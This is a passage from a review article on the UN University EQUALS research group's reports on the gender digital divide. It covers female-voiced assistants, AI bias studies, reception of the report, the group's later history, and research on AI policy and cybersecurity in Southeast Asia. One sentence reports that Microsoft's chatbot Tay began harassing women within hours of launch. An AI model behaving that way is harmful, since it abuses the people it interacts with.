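The text-to-speech programs were different. Nearly all had neutral names, and 84% let users choose among male and female voices.

Pitch is a crude test, and the case study mentions no second listener to check the classifications. Even so, misclassifications are unlikely to overturn a majority as large as 68%. A bigger limitation is that the study counts every product equally, whether it has a hundred users or a hundred million, so it describes what developers offer rather than what most people hear. Sey and Hafkin include no test of whether female voices change how users think about women, a question UNESCO took up in a publication later in 2019. The difference between the two kinds of product suggests that developers gave female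 identities mainly to software that acts like a secretary, which is consistent with the stereotype.

### Documented and predicted harms from AI

In the report's last chapter, Dhanaraj Thakur, Ana Brandusescu and Nnenna Nwakanma of the World Wide Web Foundation argue that AI will reproduce existing discrimination against women unless people deliberately design it not to. They reviewed other researchers' work and did no experiments of their own. They are mainly concerned with poorer countries, but most of their evidence comes from rich ones, so they often have to extrapolate.

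Thakur and colleagues identify three sources of unintended discrimination. One is technical. A system learns from examples and performs badly on people who are rare among them. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown in 2018 that commercial programs for analysing faces were most accurate for men with lighter skin and much less accurate for women with darker skin, though their error rates describe the software of that time. Thakur and colleagues predict that new image collections in poorer countries will have a similar flaw, because the photographs will come from the internet and more men than women there are online. The reasoning is plausible, but they cite no collection in which this had happened.

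Another source of bias is the economic setting. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had studied an online advertisement for careers in science and technology, meant to reach both sexes in more than 190 countries. More men than women saw it, although women who saw it were more likely to click. Many advertisers want to reach young women, and their competition raises the price, so a system that tries to get the most views for its money will show the advertisement to more men. This can happen without anyone intending it or writing a rule that treats women differently. An earlier experiment had found that Google showed women fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs, but the experimenters could not establish why.

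Thakur and colleagues also warn that a few dominant platforms could spread distorted ideas about women, particularly in countries where people have little choice of news source. They cite surveys in which 86% of regular internet users in several African countries regularly got news from social media. This figure measures the platforms' reach, but not what they showed people or whether it affected women.

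The last of the three is social norms and language. Google Translate often turned gender-neutral pronouns into "he", and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which had the personality of a young woman, began harassing women within hours of its launch on Twitter. Both cases are well documented, but two examples are too few to show how common the problem was.

Sey and Hafkin's contributors describe deliberate abuse as well as unintended effects. People were already using machine learning to make fake pornographic videos of real women, including in India. The contributors also warn that someone could buy profiles from data brokers to target women's groups, but they report no case of this.

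The chapter concludes that most of the evidence shows AI making gender inequality worse. Its examples cannot support "most", because the researchers looked for cases of harm instead of taking a representative sample of AI systems. The chapter also mentions some uses that might help women, such as software that finds discouraging language in job advertisements, but offers no results for these either. It contains no study supporting one of the key findings, that ride-sharing algorithms may pay men more than women.

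The job advertisement is the strongest case, because the researchers identified the mechanism as well as the unequal result. The usual legal remedy may fail in such a case, because many courts require proof that someone intended to discriminate, and here no one did. Thakur and colleagues therefore propose that governments require audits for bias in algorithms that make important decisions, so that a woman would not have to prove a programmer's or advertiser's intent.

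## Reception and later gender research at the institute, 2019–2026

The EQUALS Research Group launched the 2019 report in New York on 15 March, during the annual session of the UN Commission on the Status of Women. In the press release, UNU's rector, David Malone, described the report as "widely welcomed" by the UN, NGOs and companies (EQUALS Research Group, 2019). His remark is poor evidence of how the field received the report, because his own university had produced it and few outsiders could have read more than the previous September's summary by launch day.

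### News coverage and the Internet Governance Forum

Policy news services covered the launch by summarising the findings. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD 2019), which follows UN negotiations, published the most detailed summary. It gave the 26% gap in mobile internet use as a global figure, although GSMA's estimate covers only low- and middle-income countries. IISD also wrote that training women to stay safe could avert harassment, stalking and surveillance. The press release makes nearly the opposite point, that getting more women online may expose more of them to abuse unless the institutions that tolerate it change. Like IISD, Digital Watch, a service that follows internet policy, did not question the evidence. Its shorter notice of Sey and Hafkin gave the number of barriers as six but listed seven.

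The institute presented the findings again that November at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. About 30 people attended in person and one online, according to IGF's *EQUALS Research Open Forum on Gender Digital Equality* (2019). They agreed that technology alone would not close the gap, but not on what to do about the lack of comparable data from developing countries, the problem that had led EQUALS to emphasise research. One of the three questions set for the session was how to stop AI and other new technologies from reproducing existing inequalities.

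### UNESCO's publication on voice assistants

Two months after the launch, another part of the EQUALS partnership, the Skills Coalition, published *I'd Blush if I Could* (West, Kraut and Chew 2019), which UNESCO had prepared for it. The title is the reply that Apple's assistant Siri once gave to a sexist insult. The publication is separate from the institute's 2019 report, though the two have similar subjects and the same funder, Germany's development ministry.

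One of its three parts argues that assistants with the personalities of obliging young women reinforce prejudice. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* reports UNESCO's explanation that the assistants have female names and a submissive manner because hardly any women work on the teams that build them. The institute recorded the names, voices and appearance of 129 products, but these data can neither confirm nor refute UNESCO's explanation.

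The documented link between the publications is in the part on digital skills, where West and colleagues list the 2019 report as a "supporting publication". They also quote the EQUALS Research Group's claim that gender divides widen as technologies become more sophisticated and expensive, as evidence that gaps in digital skills are growing. The quotation does not support this, because Sey and Hafkin were comparing different technologies, such as phones and mobile internet, at about the same date. A wider gap for the more advanced technology does not mean that either gap is growing over time.

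The publications also differ on the size of the skills gap. West and colleagues estimate that men are about four times as likely as women to have advanced skills such as programming. The averages in the 2019 report, another EQUALS publication from the same spring, are 7.8% of men and 3.5% of women, a ratio of just over two to one. The estimates may cover different countries or skills.

UNESCO co-led the Skills Coalition, and staff of ITU, GSMA and the German agency GIZ sat on the working group for its publication, so the publication's citation of the 2019 report is a citation by a partner. Another partner citation appears in the EQUALS Research Group's *Evidence to Impact* (2025), where Jaimee Stuart of the institute and Mamello Thinyane of the University of South Australia cite Sey and Hafkin for the general claim that women are behind in access, skills and leadership.

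### The research group changes hands

At a session in October 2023, Michael Best recalled that he had wanted the 2019 report to be something like the UN's Human Development Report, with new indices and a review of each country. Araba Sey, he said, thought this unrealistic and proposed an overview that the group could finish in two years (transcript: Digital Watch, *Measuring Gender Digital Inequality in the Global South*, 2023). His account helps to explain why so much of Part One consists of other organisations' statistics.

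By then the institute no longer led the group. Best told the session that the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and Georgia Tech now ran it. The institute still led it at the Internet Governance Forum in November 2019, so the change came in the intervening four years. The biographies in the 2025 report narrow this only slightly, listing Sey as leader from 2017 to 2019 and Moon Choi of KAIST as co-leader in 2023 and 2024.

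Neither source gives a reason, but part of it is probably that the people who had built the group left Macau. Best, who founded it, had returned to Georgia Tech, and Sey later became deputy director of Research ICT Africa, one of the organisations behind the After Access surveys.

The name change is harder to trace because the website's copy of the March 2019 press release, UNU Macau's *New EQUALS Report Unveils Persistent Digital Gaps*, now uses the institute's later name when identifying the group's leader. The forum's programme still used the old name, so the institute probably adopted the new one after November 2019.

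The group seems to have been less active in the intervening years. According to *EQUAL Global Partnership Research Coalition Annual Meeting* (2023), a machine-written summary from Digital Watch, the group had 34 active members from 19 institutions in October 2023 and wanted to "reinvigorate" itself. Choi hoped to publish a second report in October 2024 and another every year or two after that. The second report came out on 10 July 2025, about nine months late, as the first had been.

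The second report is smaller, with 33 authors, nine chapters and seven case studies. KAIST funded and led it. EQUALS's *Evidence to Impact* (2025) lists its four sections as digital skills, digital inclusion and education, the digital economy, and AI and cybersecurity. Sey returned as a section editor.

In March 2025 EQUALS adopted a new mission, which moved its target date from 2030 to 2035 and set a target of reaching 100 million women and girls (Ranjan, 2025, *EQUALS Global Partnership Launches New Mission for Digital Gender Equality*). The coalitions' goals for 2019 had no numerical target, but counting the women whom projects reach would not show whether the gap had narrowed. At the July launch, the partnership announced that it would replace its coalitions with "workstreams" (ITU, 2025, *EQUALS Research Report 2025*).

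The 2019 report has not had a new edition. The suggested citation on a UNU web page for the report (Sey and Hafkin) lists it as a 2026 publication of UNU-IIGH, the university's institute for global health. But the same page gives the publication date as 14 March 2019 and describes the work as the group's first report. The page is a relisting, and its suggested citation has the wrong year and institute.

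### EQUALS-EU and the Macau workshop

The institute stayed in the partnership after it gave up the research group. From January 2021 to December 2023 it took part in EQUALS-EU, a consortium of 19 mostly European organisations. The European Union funded the consortium through its Horizon 2020 research programme, and GSMA helped to lead it. The project focused on women who start businesses or social ventures, and its activities included hackathons and "innovation camps".

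Tamara Dancheva of GSMA told the 2023 session that researchers had held focus groups in 22 countries. The project used these and other research to develop a proposed "gender-inclusive innovation standard", which covers both products and the conditions in which people develop them. One recommendation is to use gender-inclusive language, for which the project published a vocabulary.

The institute's role was mainly to exchange knowledge with partners outside Europe and draw attention to Macau, according to UNU Macau's *EQUALS-EU* (2021). In May 2023 it helped organise an innovation camp for the Greater Bay Area, the region around Macau, Hong Kong and Guangzhou. On 24 November 2023 it held a workshop in Macau for about 40 people. Five local women, including a lawyer, a master's student and the operations manager of a pastry shop, discussed their experiences of technology. About 30 participants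 then split into four groups to suggest ideas for a plan to make digital life in Macau more inclusive.

Stuart, who managed the institute's part in the project, called the workshop "a significant step towards bridging the gender digital divide" in Macau. The account by UNU Macau (2023) does not support such a strong claim, because it lists none of the groups' ideas and gives no figures on the divide before or after the workshop.

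### AI policy and security in Southeast Asia

From 2023, the institute's research focused mainly on AI and online safety in Southeast Asia. The 2019 report had chapters on both subjects, but they were a small part of a global survey of access, skills and leadership.

The partnership changed less than the institute did. Three of the four sections in the 2025 report still concern skills, inclusion and the economy, but all three of the institute's contributions are in the fourth, on AI and cybersecurity. Funding may explain some of the difference, because Australia and South Korea paid for much of the institute's new work through programmes on cybersecurity and "critical technologies".

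The first large product was *Gender-Sensitive AI Policy in Southeast Asia* by Fournier-Tombs, Lee and colleagues, which the institute prepared for ITU's regional office and published in January 2023. The researchers examined AI policy in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. All four countries had plans that mentioned gender in passing, but none treated it in depth as a source of risk. The plans called for fairness without identifying the groups that already faced discrimination.

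Fournier-Tombs and colleagues recommended that each country set up a task force to assess how AI systems affect women, especially in policing, hiring, biometric identification and essential services. They also proposed guidelines on gender, technical standards for every stage of a system's life, and more women in AI development and policymaking. The assessments resemble the audits that Dhanaraj Thakur and colleagues had proposed in the 2019 report, but the researchers addressed the new proposals to particular governments whose plans they had read.

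It is hard to tell whether those governments acted on them. Alex Högback, who managed the wider project for ITU, writes in the 2025 report that the four countries had made "important progress" by the time the project ended in December 2024. Högback describes workshops, technical assistance and a network of women who make AI policy, but cites no law or national plan that changed as a result.

In May 2024 the institute and UN Women published two further studies. Both concern the "women, peace and security" agenda, a set of UN commitments that began with a Security Council resolution in 2000 and aims to protect women in conflicts and give them a part in decisions about peace. UN Women's *Artificial Intelligence and the Women, Peace and Security Agenda in South-East Asia* (2024), by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the institute, sorts gender bias in AI into four types: discrimination, stereotyping,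 exclusion and insecurity. According to UNU Macau, the research plan included a meeting of experts, who would supply background papers and check the preliminary results.

The study also divides AI by purpose, into systems for peace, systems for conflict and neutral systems. Even a system built for peace can leave women worse off than men. Stuart and Fournier-Tombs (2024), in *New UN Research Reveals Impact of AI and Cybersecurity*, give the example of software that helps to prevent conflicts or record human rights abuses. Women benefit less from it if they have less access to it or if the software is biased. They therefore recommend reducing the risks of existing systems, especially on social media, and building new ones to support women's part in peacemaking. These findings classify possible benefits and harms but do not estimate how often either occurs.

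### Online threats to women's organisations

The other study, Stuart (2024), *Cybersecurity threats, vulnerabilities and resilience among women human rights defenders*, has more direct evidence. It compared women's civil society organisations in the region with organisations that did not work on gender. The women's organisations reported more threats and felt more at risk. The differences were largest for harassment, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details without consent). One interviewee described an intruder who broke into an online conference on women's empowerment and took over the shared screen. The organisers cancelled that day's event.

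For the 2025 report, Stuart and Thinyane analysed survey answers from 57 people at women's organisations in six countries. About two-thirds were executives. Half or more reported that their organisation had security training, a security policy or a way to report incidents, and 48% reported dedicated technical support, but 27% reported none of these. Only 44% thought their organisation could recover easily from an attack.

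People whose organisations had more of these measures rated their resilience higher, with a correlation of 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Stuart and Thinyane conclude that organisations with more measures are more resilient, but the survey shows only that people in them are more confident, because the same person reported the measures and judged the resilience. An optimistic executive might overstate both, and an organisation that had never faced a serious attack might be confident for that reason alone.

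In another case study in the 2025 report, Min Yang and Stuart examined what such organisations post on social media. UN Women gave them a list of 88 organisations, of which 34 posted regularly about women, peace and security. Nearly all were in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. The researchers collected about ten posts from each and kept the 238 that were relevant, were readable in English or machine translation, and had at least one reaction or view.

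About half of the posts were meant to raise awareness, 27% advertised events and 15% were appeals to take part or donate. The most common theme was women as active peacemakers (79 posts), followed by preventing violence against women (50). Only 15 posts were about women's safety online. The organisations therefore posted little about the danger Stuart had found they faced, perhaps because they posted mainly to promote their own causes.

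Yang and Stuart counted what organisations posted on social media but did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind or behaviour. Their data therefore give less support to their description of social media as a "powerful peacebuilding tool" than to their observation that information on preventing violence was scattered across platforms, with little sign of a common strategy.

### The capabilities approach to cybersecurity

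Stuart and Thinyane's chapter in the 2025 report offers a theory of why the same technology can leave women less safe than men. They take it from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that governments should judge well-being by what people are really able to do and be, and not just by what they own. The chapter's example of a password manager illustrates the main terms:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
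|---|---|---|
| Resource | Something a person can use | A password manager |
| Conversion factor | Whatever helps her turn the resource into a result | Knowing how to use the software |
| Capability | A real opportunity to do or be something she has reason to value | Being able to keep her accounts secure |
| Functioning | What she actually does or is | Keeping her accounts secure |
| Unfreedom | A missing conversion factor that blocks the capability | No training in the software |

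Conversion factors can also be social. A woman whose family expects her to share her phone with her husband has the device but cannot keep her messages private. The approach thus gives a theoretical basis to the 2019 report's distinction between having a phone and controlling it.

To find out which factors matter, Stuart and Thinyane searched three databases for research on gender and cybersecurity. They screened 33 articles and kept 23. They coded the text under headings taken from Sen's theory and sorted the factors into three groups: personal, socio-political and environmental. "Environmental" usually refers to physical surroundings, such as distance from a clinic, but they widened it to include laws and government policy.

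Personal factors include confidence. Men are generally more confident in security tasks, though it is unclear whether this makes them behave more safely. Social factors include stereotypes, family duties and a shortage of mentors for women in the profession. Laws can help by protecting privacy, or do harm where governments use them to silence activists.

The evidence is thinner than the list of factors suggests. Stuart and Thinyane searched for the word "cybersecurity", which they acknowledge left out research on privacy, surveillance and bullying that does not use the term. Much of the remaining research is about employees who follow company security rules or about women's careers in the industry. The chapter begins with online abuse but covers relatively little research on it.

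Stuart and Thinyane maintain that this gap does not affect their conclusion that Sen's approach suits the subject. But they sorted the articles under Sen's headings from the start, so it is unsurprising that the headings fitted. The review shows that the approach can organise existing research. Showing that it explains women's insecurity better than another theory would require comparing the two.

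The chapter's practical proposal is a new way to assess risk. Security specialists usually start from a computer system or an organisation and ask what could damage it. Stuart and Thinyane would start from a person:

1. Identify the people at risk.
2. List what they want to be able to do online.
3. Work out which incidents could prevent this, and which personal, social and legal conditions make them more likely or more harmful.
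4. Choose protections that deal with those conditions as well as the technical threat.

The example illustrating the steps is about women human rights defenders and uses interviews from Stuart's 2024 study. These women want to communicate privately on social media, but harassment, phishing, spyware, weak legal protection and a lack of digital skills threaten their ability to do so. A more secure messaging service would address some of the technical threats, but not the weak legal protection or the lack of skills.

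The example is least developed at the last step, when an organisation must decide what to do. Stuart and Thinyane suggest training, campaigns against hostile social norms and stronger laws, but do not say which should come first or who should pay. A small organisation without technical staff could arrange training but not change the law by itself. Stuart and Thinyane also did not test whether organisations that use the method suffer fewer or less harmful attacks.
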